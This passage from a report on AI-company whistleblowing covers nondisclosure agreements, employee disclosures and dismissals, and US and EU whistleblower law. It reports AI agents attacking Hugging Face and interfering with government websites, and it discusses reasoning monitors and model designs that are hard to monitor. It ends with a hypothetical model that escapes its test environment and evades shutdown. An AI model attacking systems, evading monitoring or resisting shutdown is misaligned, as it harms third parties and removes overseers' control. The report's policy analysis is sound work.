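The consent requirement would probably matter most for a concealed safety finding, because the company would learn about a report before the government did. The whistleblowers asked the SEC to inspect every OpenAI contract containing a nondisclosure agreement, fine the company for each improper one, and make it tell past and current staff about their right to report.

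These remained allegations. In *OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say*, The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that the SEC had responded to the complaint, but the newspaper could not establish whether the agency had opened an investigation. Wilson and colleagues described the case as unresolved in June 2025.

In a letter to Altman dated 1 August, Senator Chuck Grassley (2024) asked for the revised agreements and for records of every request employees had made since 2023 to disclose information to federal authorities, including whether OpenAI had permitted it. Those records would show whether the consent requirement had ever stopped a report.

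### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

In 2024, after the OpenAI story, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said publicly that his company had never tied nondisparagement clauses to vested equity, but had routinely included them in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States. He said that Anthropic had been removing them since 1 June, that people who had already signed were free to say so, and that the company would not enforce the clauses against anyone raising safety concerns.

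McCandlish also said that some past agreements had been "unclear" about whether signers could mention them. A former employee replied that theirs had explicitly forbidden discussing its existence or terms. Anthropic later released that person from the whole clause.

Employees who refused to sign had much less to lose at Anthropic than at OpenAI. Severance is usually a few weeks' or months' extra pay, so someone who refuses to sign loses money they had not yet earned. Employers also have an ordinary reason to want such a clause. A dismissed employee can tell their side in public, while the company may be unable to answer without revealing confidential information about other staff or inviting a lawsuit.

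In November 2026, some Google DeepMind employees in London still had nondisparagement terms in their contracts, which barred them from criticising Google even after they left. International Business Times' *Google AI Researchers Want Google to Remove Contract Clauses* (2026) summarises a Washington Post investigation based on one contract and interviews with two current employees. Google says it does not enforce the terms against former employees and has changed them for new hires, but staff also want them removed from existing contracts.

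*Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that many employees had signed the clause as a condition of employment and that dozens joined an internal discussion about it. One employee said that even if Google could not enforce it, "the reason is to basically intimidate people." The employees' concern is reasonable, because an assurance from today's managers may not bind their successors, and if Google does not intend to use the clause, it would lose nothing by deleting it.

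Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard* reported in October 2026 that AI companies were increasingly suing competitors and former employees to protect confidential information. The lawyers it cites attribute this to fierce competition for engineers, not to whistleblowing. The suits could still deter an employee who is thinking of taking a document to a journalist.

### What confidentiality protects

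Developers have good reasons to keep some things secret. A model's *weights* are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. The Institute for Law & AI argues that if the law protected every disclosure about frontier models, a company could obtain a rival's weights and research methods by hiring one of its employees. Developers would then have less reason to invest in research.

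Security flaws are another example, because the vulnerabilities that METR found at Anthropic would have helped an attacker if they had been published before the company fixed them. Evidence that a model can help make a biological weapon may include the prompts and answers that someone would need to make one.

Wilson and colleagues reply that a whistleblower can often report the result of a safety test without revealing how the company ran it, and that few whistleblowers are known to have exposed trade secrets. Their argument is persuasive for an initial warning, but a result without the method behind it is hard for an outsider to check. An employee who leaves out the sensitive details may have to rely on their own word, as Wigand did.

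This supports limiting who may receive the most sensitive evidence, and US law broadly takes that approach. It doesn't justify a nondisparagement clause that forbids criticism based on public information, or a ban on mentioning that the clause exists.

### Which terms the law overrides

Rule 21F-17 bars companies from using a contract to stop someone from reporting a possible securities violation to the SEC. A safety finding qualifies only if it bears on what the company told investors, for instance because the company advertised safety tests that it then skipped. Wilson and colleagues point out that a developer with no public safety commitments could build something dangerous and leave its employees with nothing to report under this rule.

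Since 2016, the Defend Trade Secrets Act has given people immunity from civil and criminal liability for disclosing a trade secret "in confidence" to a federal, state or local official or to a lawyer, if they do so solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity also covers a court filing made under seal, but not disclosure to a newspaper. An employee who suspects a violation but is unsure what to do can therefore show the evidence to a lawyer first.

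California's SB 53 goes further for the employees and dangers it covers. Gantt explains that the law's ban on obstructing protected disclosures applies to contracts as well as internal rules and policies, so a developer cannot use a broad nondisclosure or nondisparagement agreement to block those disclosures.

A contract can still generally forbid an employee from giving a concealed finding to a journalist, an independent researcher or another developer. It may also forbid them from telling an official about a danger that involves no illegal conduct and falls outside SB 53. Courts sometimes refuse to enforce a nondisclosure agreement against a whistleblower because doing so would harm the public, but the employee has to decide whether to speak before knowing what a court would do. Many employees may not know their rights. One AI employee, quoted by Wilson and colleagues from an anonymous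 survey, said they had not known of any government channel for whistleblowers and had believed that using one would breach their confidentiality agreements.

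## What AI employees have disclosed since 2024

Despite these restrictions, employees of AI companies have spoken publicly far more often than cigarette company employees did. Since early 2024 they have published open letters, explained their resignations in essays and interviews, complained to regulators and talked to reporters. Most have given opinions about their employers' behavior. Fewer have revealed facts, and hardly any have released internal documents.

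### Shane Jones and Microsoft's image generator

In December 2023 Shane Jones, an engineering manager at Microsoft, found a way round the safeguards on DALL-E 3, the OpenAI model behind Microsoft's image generator, Copilot Designer. He reported the flaw to Microsoft, which referred him to OpenAI. He then posted a public letter asking OpenAI to withdraw the model, but deleted the letter when Microsoft's lawyers told him to.

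In January 2024 Jones wrote to members of Congress and the attorney general of Washington state, and in March he wrote to Microsoft's board and the head of the Federal Trade Commission. He told them that the tool produced violent and sexualised images, sometimes from harmless-looking prompts, and that Microsoft had refused to take it off the market. He still worked at Microsoft when he published the March letters. Within days, the company had blocked some of the prompts he complained about.

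Copilot Designer was already on sale, so anyone could enter the same prompts and see the results, much as outside scientists could test cigarette smoke. Jones's inside knowledge mattered mainly because it showed that Microsoft had known of the problem for about three months. If an employee were worried about an unreleased model, the public could not test it for themselves.

### Dismissals and resignations at OpenAI in 2024

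In April 2024 OpenAI fired two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking confidential information. The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks* notes that Aschenbrenner had belonged to the Superalignment team, which was looking for ways to control AI far more capable than today's. According to Silicon UK, it was not clear at the time what the two had allegedly leaked.

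Aschenbrenner gave his side that June in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said he had shared a brainstorming document on safety and security with three outside researchers, after removing anything he thought sensitive. When he asked what was confidential, OpenAI pointed to a line about planning for human-level AI by 2027 or 2028. He also said he had sent board members a memo warning that OpenAI's security was too weak to keep out foreign spies, and that the company had cited this memo as a reason for firing him instead of giving him a warning. OpenAI denied that his security concerns had led to his dismissal. The public learned about the memo from his description, which is much weaker evidence than the text.

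Jan Leike, who had helped lead the same team, resigned in May and wrote that safety at OpenAI had "taken a back seat to shiny products". Fortune (2024) reported that by August around half of the company's safety-focused staff had left within a few months. An outsider could reasonably conclude that many safety staff were unhappy, but could not tell from the departures whether any particular model was dangerous.

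In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had rushed the safety testing of its GPT-4 Omni model to meet a May release date, although employees had objected to the schedule. According to Press Herald (2024), the haste undermined a safety pledge the company had made to the White House a year earlier. A spokesperson replied, "We didn’t cut corners on our safety process", but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for staff. The report appeared about two months after the release and described how OpenAI had carried out the tests, but it did not reveal a dangerous result.

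### The "Right to Warn" letter

On 4 June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. Six signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. The signatories argued that AI companies know a great deal about the dangers of their systems but have only weak obligations to tell governments. They wrote that ordinary whistleblower protections would not help much, because these focus on illegal activity and many of the risks were not yet regulated.

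They asked the companies to commit to four principles:

- Companies would not forbid criticism over risks, or punish it by withholding pay that an employee had already earned.
- Employees would have an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
- Employees could also raise concerns with the public, provided they protected trade secrets.
- Companies would not retaliate against employees who published confidential information about risks after other channels had failed.

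The last principle would matter most for a concealed finding, but it is also the hardest for a company to accept, because an employee might decide too early that the other channels had failed. OpenAI replied that its staff already had ways to raise concerns, including an anonymous hotline. The signatories did not reveal any concealed findings.

### Research that staff said OpenAI held back

Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the signatories, told Fortune (2024) that there had been a "chilling effect" on OpenAI employees who tried to publish research on the risks of highly capable AI. He also said the company's communications and lobbying staff had gained influence over what was appropriate to publish. OpenAI did not respond to the magazine's request for comment.

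OpenAI's economists made a similar complaint in 2025. In December, WIRED reported that the company had become more reluctant to publish research on AI's possible harm to the economy. One economist, Tom Cunningham, had left after telling colleagues that the team faced a conflict between careful analysis and advocacy for the company. OpenAI disputed this and said it had expanded its economic research.

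Both complaints resemble Victor DeNoble's, but they are much harder to check. DeNoble had a finished manuscript that a journal had accepted, and Congress could eventually release it. The OpenAI staff described pressure over what to publish but did not disclose an unpublished study. The economists' work was also about jobs rather than dangerous models. So outsiders could not judge whether the company was suppressing important results or just turning down weak papers.

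### Resignations and the mass letter of 2026

The radio station KFGO recounted three cases at OpenAI that became public in one week of February 2026. A researcher resigned over the company's plan to put ads in ChatGPT and wrote in the New York Times that the ads could manipulate users. An engineer wrote on X that he finally felt "the existential threat that AI is posing". The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired a senior safety executive after she opposed the release of AI erotica. OpenAI said it had fired her for sexually discriminating against a male colleague, an allegation she called "absolutely false". At about the same time, Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, resigned and warned in a public letter that the world was in peril.

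The public learned from these cases that some insiders objected strongly to their employers' plans. But the researcher and the engineer were judging AI products and progress that outsiders could also see, and Sharma's letter was mostly about his values and fears.

The attack on Hugging Face in July prompted many more employees to speak. That month, over a thousand staff of leading AI companies signed an open letter calling for slower development of the most advanced systems, so that safety work could catch up. According to the three researchers whom OpenAI later fired, 394 of the signatories worked at OpenAI. Their numbers gave the signatories some protection, because a company would find it very hard to fire hundreds of its staff for signing a letter. However, a letter meant for employees of several competing companies is a poor place to reveal one company's confidential test results, so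 this one mainly showed how many insiders wanted to slow down.

Several senior people left OpenAI's safety and ethics teams that summer. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists the head of safety systems, the head of ethics, a former head of mission alignment and a former leader of AI safety teams.

In September a researcher at Anthropic resigned, partly because of the attack on Hugging Face, and gave dire warnings about where AI was heading. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) notes that the resignation drew attention from lawmakers and others outside the field. OpenAI had acknowledged the attack weeks earlier, but the resignation mattered because it showed how seriously an expert at a rival company took it.

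David Robinson left OpenAI after three and a half years and published an essay in *The Atlantic* on 3 October. He called the company's culture "broken" and argued that AI developers need safety standards as strict as those of nuclear power plants. 650 KENI's *OpenAI Safety Worker Alleges Company's Culture Is Broken* (2026) also reports OpenAI's reply that it does not let its models become more capable than it can safely manage, and had paused training of its most advanced models until it had more safeguards.

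### The dismissals at OpenAI in autumn 2026

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI fired three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak was also the technical contact for METR. Wang, a programme manager, had coined the term "pacing", which the July letter used for the slowdown it called for.

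All three had worked on ways to monitor AI models by reading their reasoning. Many models write out intermediate steps before they answer or act, and a developer can check these for signs of bad behaviour. Some new designs improve performance but leave less of the reasoning readable. On 1 September *The Information*, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's new Astra model used such a design. OpenAI apparently suspected a leak and started looking for its source.

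Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), which summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation, reports that in September OpenAI's security team called the three researchers into meetings and asked them to unlock their personal phones. The team then asked to see their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Some of the chats used disappearing messages. The company suspected the researchers of passing details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, one of the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack. It may have been unusually worried about security at the time, because shortly before the dismissals police had arrested an OpenAI engineer for allegedly bugging an executive meeting room.

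The researchers gave their account in posts on X and in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, which they published on 8 October. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny leaking the information about Astra and say they do not know who did. They add that the article harmed their efforts to get AI companies to agree on limits to designs that are hard to monitor.

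Each of them reported a different reason for the dismissal:

- Korbak said that OpenAI told him verbally that it was firing him for the way he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. According to Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, he replied publicly, "Talking to METR was my job." The joint letter concedes that OpenAI was still working out its rules for the investigation while it was under way, and maintains that he made every effort to follow them.
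- Balesni said that OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He had been trying to arrange a commitment between companies to keep AI reasoning readable. He says that he coordinated this with executives and board members, checked in with his managers and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.
- Wang said that OpenAI fired her for accessing an executive's email. The company had given her access for recruiting, and she says she asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it. It failed to do so, and she later opened a sensitive message by accident. She says she told the executive within minutes.

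OpenAI says all three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information." The company told NPR that each had broken the rules more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. In a statement quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), it said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". In an internal memo that the company shared with NPR, a research leader strongly agreed with the researchers' recommendations and added, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns."

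OpenAI has not publicly identified the information, the rule or the dates involved, so outsiders cannot tell who is right. It may have good reasons, since describing a leaked design would spread it further. But it could privately tell the three researchers what it believes they did wrong, and Balesni publicly invited it to write to them. Korbak says he received only a general explanation, which makes it hard for him to defend himself. Disappearing messages may also leave the researchers unable to prove that they shared nothing confidential.

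Both sides may also be partly right. The researchers do not deny talking to outsiders, and even an employee whose job involves such conversations can reveal more than the company has authorised. But a company can enforce a real rule selectively against people whose opinions it dislikes. Without the evidence, it is unclear how strong OpenAI's case is against each researcher.

Whatever the reason for the dismissals, they could discourage other staff from speaking up. Wang wrote that current employees would conclude they could be next if they raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups. Korbak and colleagues feared that OpenAI would use the episode to limit METR's access. On 12 September Sam Altman had publicly promised independent evaluators "employee-like access", and the company says it still intends to bring evaluators in. Employees now need to know exactly what they may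 tell those evaluators, and the three asked OpenAI to put this in writing.

### The congressional letter and earlier internal warnings

On 29 October twenty Democratic members of the House of Representatives, led by Greg Casar of Texas, wrote to Altman about the dismissals. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that they asked him to promise not to fire staff who share safety information. They also asked what the three had shared, with whom, and whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising concerns or talking to safety groups. They sent 11 sets of questions in total and requested answers by 13 November. OpenAI had no legal duty to reply because the letter was not a subpoena.

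Citing the New York Times, the lawmakers also wrote that two OpenAI employees had told executives, months before the Hugging Face attack, that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives reportedly replied that tests had to move fast so the models could ship on time. OpenAI had answered an earlier letter from Casar on 31 August without mentioning these warnings.

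If the account is accurate, this is one of the clearest examples so far of a concealed finding that came from AI employees. The two employees had identified a specific weakness and the executives knew about it, but the public heard only after a serious incident. OpenAI's own tests partly support the warning. On the day of the letter, the company said that its new monitors, when run on records of the attack, flagged the breach more than 30 hours in advance. This result probably overstates what monitoring would have achieved in July, because by then the company knew what kind of behaviour to look for.

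### Comparison with the Williams papers

No AI employee is publicly known to have released internal safety research on the scale of the papers that Merrell Williams copied. The table classifies the main disclosures by the new information they contained and the form in which it became public.

| Disclosure | What was new to the public | Form |
|---|---|---|
| Jones on Copilot Designer, 2024 | Microsoft had known of the problem for months | Fact, in signed letters |
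| OpenAI's exit terms, 2024 | Staff risked losing their equity if they refused to sign | Documents |
| Aschenbrenner's security memo, 2024 | He had warned the board about weak security | Author's description |
| "Right to Warn" letter, 2024 | Staff wanted protection for disclosing risks | Opinion and demands |
| GPT-4 Omni testing, 2024 | OpenAI had rushed its safety tests | Fact, in a newspaper |
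| OpenAI's economic research, 2025 | Staff disagreed with the company over publication | Allegation, in a magazine |
| Letter on slowing development, 2026 | Over a thousand staff wanted a slowdown | Opinion |
| Warnings about monitoring, 2026 | Executives had heard of a weakness before the attack | Fact, in a newspaper |

Only one disclosure in the table rested on a substantial set of internal documents. It concerned OpenAI's employment contracts, and it quickly led the company to give up most of the terms. Altman could dispute how much he had known about the terms, but not the terms themselves. Critics of OpenAI's safety testing had no published test records to cite, so the company could simply deny cutting corners.

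AI employees have generally spoken much sooner than tobacco employees did. The rushed testing of GPT-4 Omni became public in about two months, while the memo in which Brown & Williamson's general counsel called nicotine addictive took 31 years. AI staff also seem to have fared better than Jeffrey Wigand, who went from running a tobacco company's research to teaching at a high school. Leike joined Anthropic soon after leaving OpenAI. Employees who can easily find a well-paid job at a competitor have less to fear from losing their current one, though competitors might also be reluctant to hire someone known for leaking.

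### Is little hidden, or do the barriers hold?

One explanation for the lack of leaked research is that developers have little to hide. They publish many unflattering test results, and their leaders often describe AI as dangerous. Altman has called for slower development. The tobacco papers were damaging because the companies had spent decades publicly disputing what their own staff believed. A leaked memo in which an AI researcher worried about losing control of a model would contradict much less of what developers have said publicly. People who resign in protest also have good reason to use their strongest evidence, and most have written about culture and priorities rather than hidden research.

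OpenAI has kept some incidents from the public. In the commentary *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch, Turner and Scorah (2026) point out that OpenAI acknowledged the attack on Hugging Face only after Hugging Face had announced the breach. Reporters later revealed that OpenAI's agents had also interfered with a German-language wiki, an Australian government health site and US government websites. People inside OpenAI knew about at least one incident, but the company kept it quiet for weeks, until outside investigators found it. Altman responded, "We have not been as fast as we would have liked." Koch, Turner and Scorah help AI whistleblowers and are arguing for outside oversight, but the sequence of events supports their point.

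The large number of employees who speak publicly can also give a false impression of how likely a leak is, because only a few of them may know about any given finding. Suppose that each person who knows about it has a 1% chance of releasing it in a given year, independently of the others. If a thousand people know, at least one of them will almost certainly release it within the year. If only 20 people know, the chance is

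1 − 0.99^20 ≈ 18%,

and it takes about five years to reach 63%. If a well-publicised dismissal halves each person's willingness to take the risk, the five-year chance drops to about 39%. These figures are invented, and colleagues do influence one another, but they show how a finding could stay secret for years at a company where hundreds of people sign open letters.

Williams was also unusual in having access to a company's most sensitive papers and little reason to be loyal to it. The AI employees with the best access are often highly paid and believe in their employer's mission, and many would worry that a leak could help a competitor or a hostile government. Their computer systems can also record which files they open, a risk Williams did not face with paper memos.

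On the present evidence, barriers to disclosure explain the absence of leaked documents better than a lack of anything to leak. OpenAI kept incidents and an internal warning from the public, and in neither case did an employee publish the underlying records. The known delays lasted weeks or months, and there is no evidence yet of a decades-long deception like that of the cigarette companies. But the absence of a large leak in less than three years is only weak evidence that there is nothing to leak. In 1990, Williams was already carrying tobacco research out of the building, yet someone looking for leaked research would have found very little.

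## Which disclosures by AI employees the law protects

A whistleblower statute forbids employers to punish people for disclosing certain kinds of information. An employee who is punished anyway has a legal claim and, if fired, may have a quick way to get the job back. No federal statute protects private-sector employees in general. The Institute for Law & AI describes a patchwork of state laws, court-made rules and federal statutes for particular industries, such as railways and food processing.

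Any such law turns on five things:

- Person. A law may cover every employee or only some, and many leave out contractors.
- Subject. Some laws protect only reports of lawbreaking, while others also protect warnings about a danger that breaks no law.
- Recipient. This is usually a manager or a government agency, and hardly ever a newspaper.
- Belief. The employee seldom has to be right, but may need reasonable grounds.
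- Remedy. This ranges from a small fine on the company to reinstatement with double back pay.

A true and important warning can lose all protection because the wrong person gave it or the wrong person received it.

### California's general law and its main gap

Most companies that develop frontier models are headquartered in California, where section 1102.5 of the state Labor Code covers employees in every industry. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for staff of AI developers, quotes the section's main provision, which protects employees who report to a government or law enforcement agency, a manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem. Employees need "reasonable cause to believe" that the information shows a violation of a statute or regulation, so they are still protected if they make a reasonable mistake.

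Section 1102.5 applies even when reporting problems is part of the employee's job, as it often is for safety researchers. Ganz and Koch (2026), in *AI Whistleblowing Law*, warn that without such a clause, an employer can argue that a tester who reported a danger was "merely doing their job".

The fines are small. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, the state can fine an employer up to $10,000 per violation, which a company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in about every ten and a half minutes. The employee can also sue for damages, which could cost the company far more. An employee punished within 90 days of a protected report may have an easier case, because California presumes retaliation unless the employer can rebut it.

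The main gap is that section 1102.5 protects only reports of lawbreaking, and a company may create a grave danger without breaking any law. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, imagine a company whose routine testing shows that a new model can plan and carry out cyberattacks that would do tens of millions of dollars in damage and cripple critical infrastructure. Under pressure from competitors, the company adds safeguards that its own staff consider easy to bypass, and misrepresents the test results in public. An employee then reports this to a government agency in confidence.

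Bullock and Arnold, writing before SB 53 became law, doubted that this employee would have any legal recourse if the company fired them. After a disaster, a prosecutor might find some broad criminal law that the company had broken. But the employee has to decide before the disaster whether to speak, without knowing what a prosecutor would later find.

### What SB 53 added

SB 53 helped ordinary employees mainly by imposing new duties on their employers. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) forbids frontier developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models. It also requires large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, to publish a safety framework and follow it. An engineer who learns that a published safety claim is false, or that the company failed to report a serious incident to the state,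 can now report the violation and rely on section 1102.5 for protection. LawAI notes that employees previously had no legal protection for correcting what a company says about its safety framework.

The statute also protects some warnings about dangers that break no law, but only from a *covered employee*, meaning one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Those incidents include theft of model weights that causes loss of property, so LawAI thinks a broad reading could cover anyone who works on information security. A narrow reading might cover only the team that handles catastrophic risks, and a court may have to decide which reading is right.

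The company must notify covered employees of their rights, either by posting a notice at work or by sending each of them a written notice every year and getting an acknowledgement. An employee who has had to acknowledge such a notice therefore has fairly good evidence that the company considers them covered. The evidence is weaker if the company notifies everyone, and Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) describes the duty as covering all employees.

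Neither SB 53 nor section 1102.5 covers contractors, although developers often use them to test models for dangerous behaviour. LawAI suggests that a contractor who works full-time for one developer on a long contract could try to persuade a court that they are really an employee.

The covered employee's warning must concern a specific and substantial danger resulting from a *catastrophic risk*. The statute defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A fall in the value of shares does not count towards the $1 billion. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things:

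- giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

Under SB 53, the employee does not have to wait until someone is hurt, because a foreseeable risk is enough. A comparison in San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* lists the law as giving no protection before harm occurs, though the article makes an exception for a predicted catastrophe. The statute's wording is broader than that. Most critical safety incidents involve actual harm, but the list of incidents determines which employees are covered and does not limit the dangers they may report.

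The size of the threatened harm is a more serious obstacle. A researcher may be sure that a model is dangerous without knowing whether it could kill 20 people or 200. LawAI also points out that a risk of hundreds of deaths in separate incidents might not qualify, and that an attack directed by a human does not count, however large it is. Bullock and Arnold's employee would have trouble on both grounds, because tens of millions of dollars is far below $1 billion and criminals would probably be directing the attacks. In California, this employee would do better to report the company's misleading statements, especially any about its compliance with its own framework, because those could be violations without a billion-dollar threat.

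A covered employee can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem. LawAI warns that "federal authority" may not include members of Congress. The list omits the state's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the developers' own incident reports, though section 1102.5 protects reports of violations to any government agency. It also omits outside evaluators, so it would not cover conversations with METR like those at issue in the October 2026 dismissals at OpenAI.

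Large frontier developers must also let covered employees report anonymously inside the company. The company must update the person who made the report every month on its investigation. It must also share the reports and its responses with officers and directors every quarter, except those accused in the report. A finding could therefore reach the company's leaders even if a manager wanted to hide it.

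An employee needs only a good-faith belief to use the internal channel, but the ban on retaliation protects only those with reasonable cause for their belief. An employee who lacks reasonable cause could therefore use the channel properly, be identified and punished by the company, and have no claim under SB 53. LawAI thinks companies will often be able to identify the author of a report, particularly if only a small safety team may use the channel. SB 53 does not explicitly forbid companies from trying to identify the author.

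Covered employees who suffer retaliation can sue, and the rules of proof favour them. The employee must show that their report probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action anyway for legitimate reasons. A company that says it fired a researcher for mishandling confidential files, for example, would need strong evidence that it would have fired them for that alone. A judge can order temporary relief while the case continues and must consider whether the punishment would frighten other employees. If the employee wins, the judge can make the company pay their legal fees.

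### New York, Illinois and Connecticut

Section 740 of New York's Labor Law, the state's general law, protects an employee who reports what they reasonably believe is "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety", even without a violation (New York State, *NY Whistleblower Law*, 2025). The danger need not threaten a minimum number of deaths. New York's law therefore does not have California's main gap. It also covers former employees and self-employed contractors, according to the definitions in New York State's *Retaliatory Action by Employers; Prohibition* (2022).

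New York's section 740 normally requires employees to make a good-faith effort to tell their employer before going to a public body, but it waives this step in some cases, such as an imminent and serious danger. Bullock and Arnold's employee would have a good claim if he or she had told the company first. The state's new AI law, the RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027, and according to the Public Press, New York will rely on section 740 to protect AI employees.

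Illinois has largely copied California's law. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* reports that the governor signed the state's AI safety law on 6 July 2026, effective 1 January 2027. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* uses the same definitions of a covered employee and a catastrophic risk, and adds the state's emergency management agency to the list of recipients, but omits California's rules of proof and provision for legal fees. It does not list retaliation among the violations that carry a civil penalty, and it does not give individuals a right to sue.

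An Illinois employee would probably be better protected under the state's general Whistleblower Act. The Institute for Law & AI says the act protects any employee who believes in good faith that the employer's activity poses a substantial and specific danger to employees or the public. According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, the new legislation also amends the act to protect good-faith reports of violations of the AI law. A product engineer in Chicago may therefore be better protected than one in San Francisco when warning about a danger that breaks no law.

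Connecticut's law is weaker. The governor signed it on 27 May 2026, according to Faegre Drinker's *Connecticut Enacts Comprehensive AI Regulation* (2026), and its whistleblower section took effect on 1 October. The law, *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (Connecticut General Assembly, 2026), does not include a model's escape from its developer's control in its definition of catastrophic risk, although an earlier draft did (Connecticut General Assembly, 2026). An employee whose job is to prevent loss of control can therefore be covered by the law but have no protection for warning about that risk, unless the model might also help make a weapon or act criminally by itself.

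The Connecticut law also forbids developers from having a rule, policy or contract that allows retaliation, which is not quite the same as forbidding retaliation itself. A company that fired one person without any written policy might argue that it had complied. The maximum penalty is $1,000 per violation, but the attorney general can also ask a court for an order against the company.

These state laws may not last. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, and the Public Press reports that in December 2025 President Trump ordered the US attorney general to sue to overturn state AI regulations.

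### The European Union

The EU's whistleblower directive, adopted in 2019, protects people who report breaches of certain EU laws that they learn about through their work. Article 87 of the EU's AI Act applies the directive to breaches of that Act. Kodama and Chen expected this protection to become enforceable in August 2026 for employees whose contracts fall under EU law. A researcher with a California contract would not normally get this protection just because the company sells its model in Europe.

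The directive covers more people than the American laws. It protects contractors, the people who work for them, and relatives who might suffer retaliation because of a report. LawAI regrets that SB 53 does not protect relatives, since couples in the San Francisco area often both work in AI. Under the directive, whistleblowers need reasonable grounds to believe that their information is true. They can report internally or go straight to the authorities, and the European AI Office has an online tool for such reports. Ganz and Koch note that the directive requires an acknowledgement within seven days and substantive feedback within three months.

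The directive also protects public disclosures, such as telling a newspaper, if the authorities received a report and took no appropriate action in time, or if there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public.

The directive protects reports of breaches, so it could in principle leave the same gap as section 1102.5. The gap is narrower in practice because the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, and a company that ignored a dangerous finding might well be breaking the law. But the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, so a company could argue that the requirement doesn't cover an internal prototype.

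A voluntary code that accompanies the AI Act may help employees who disclose risks. Its signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, promise not to retaliate against anyone who gives the authorities information about systemic risks, if that person acquired the information through work for the company. The person must have reasonable grounds to believe the information but does not need to show a breach. The clause's phrase "publishing or providing information" could arguably include public disclosure, though Kodama and Chen read it as covering reports to the authorities.

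### The proposed federal law

In May 2025 Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues, three Republicans and three Democrats in all, introduced a bill to protect AI employees throughout the United States. U.S. Congress' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) covers current and former employees and independent contractors of any company, with no computing threshold. It protects reports of three kinds:

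- security weaknesses through which someone could steal the most advanced AI technology;
- violations of federal law connected with AI;
- a "failure to appropriately respond" to a danger that is both substantial and specific and that threatens national security or the public's health or safety.

A person could report these to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, any member of Congress or someone in authority at the company, and would need only a reasonable belief in what they reported. If the company retaliated, the person would complain to the Department of Labor, and could sue in federal court if the department had not decided within 180 days. A successful claim would bring reinstatement, double back pay with interest, and damages that include legal fees. No contract could waive these rights or force the person into private arbitration first.

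The bill was still pending in July 2026, when Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues proposed ways to strengthen it in their paper *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2026). They support the bill but worry about the words "failure to appropriately respond". An employee would have to show both that a danger existed and that the company had handled it badly, and the company could cite any response, however feeble, as a defence. They know of no other federal whistleblower law with this requirement. The requirement also fits badly with the most natural first step, telling a manager about a new danger, because the company has not yet had time to respond.

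Gitau and colleagues also note that the bill leaves out violations of state law, so it would not protect an employee for reporting that a company had broken SB 53. The bill does not specify whether double back pay includes equity. According to self-reported figures they cite, engineers at Anthropic earn a median of about $557,000 a year, 44% to 57% of it in equity. A court that counted only salary would leave out roughly $245,000 to $317,000 for each year of lost pay. Foreign employees whose visas depend on their employer may also have to leave the country long before their cases end.

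### One finding and four disclosures

Suppose a developer's internal test shows that a new model can escape its test environment and evade the company's attempts to shut it down, and the company tells nobody outside. A safety researcher then tells the state attorney general, a product engineer tells a manager, an outside evaluator working under contract tells a regulator, and another safety researcher tells a newspaper. All four honestly and reasonably believe that the model is dangerous.

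For each law, the table shows who could claim protection from retaliation by the developer if that law applied to their work. For the EU, the first researcher reports to the responsible European authority instead of a state attorney general.

| Law | Researcher to attorney general | Engineer to manager | Evaluator to regulator | Researcher to newspaper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Yes, if the escape could cause a catastrophe | No, without safety duties | No | No |
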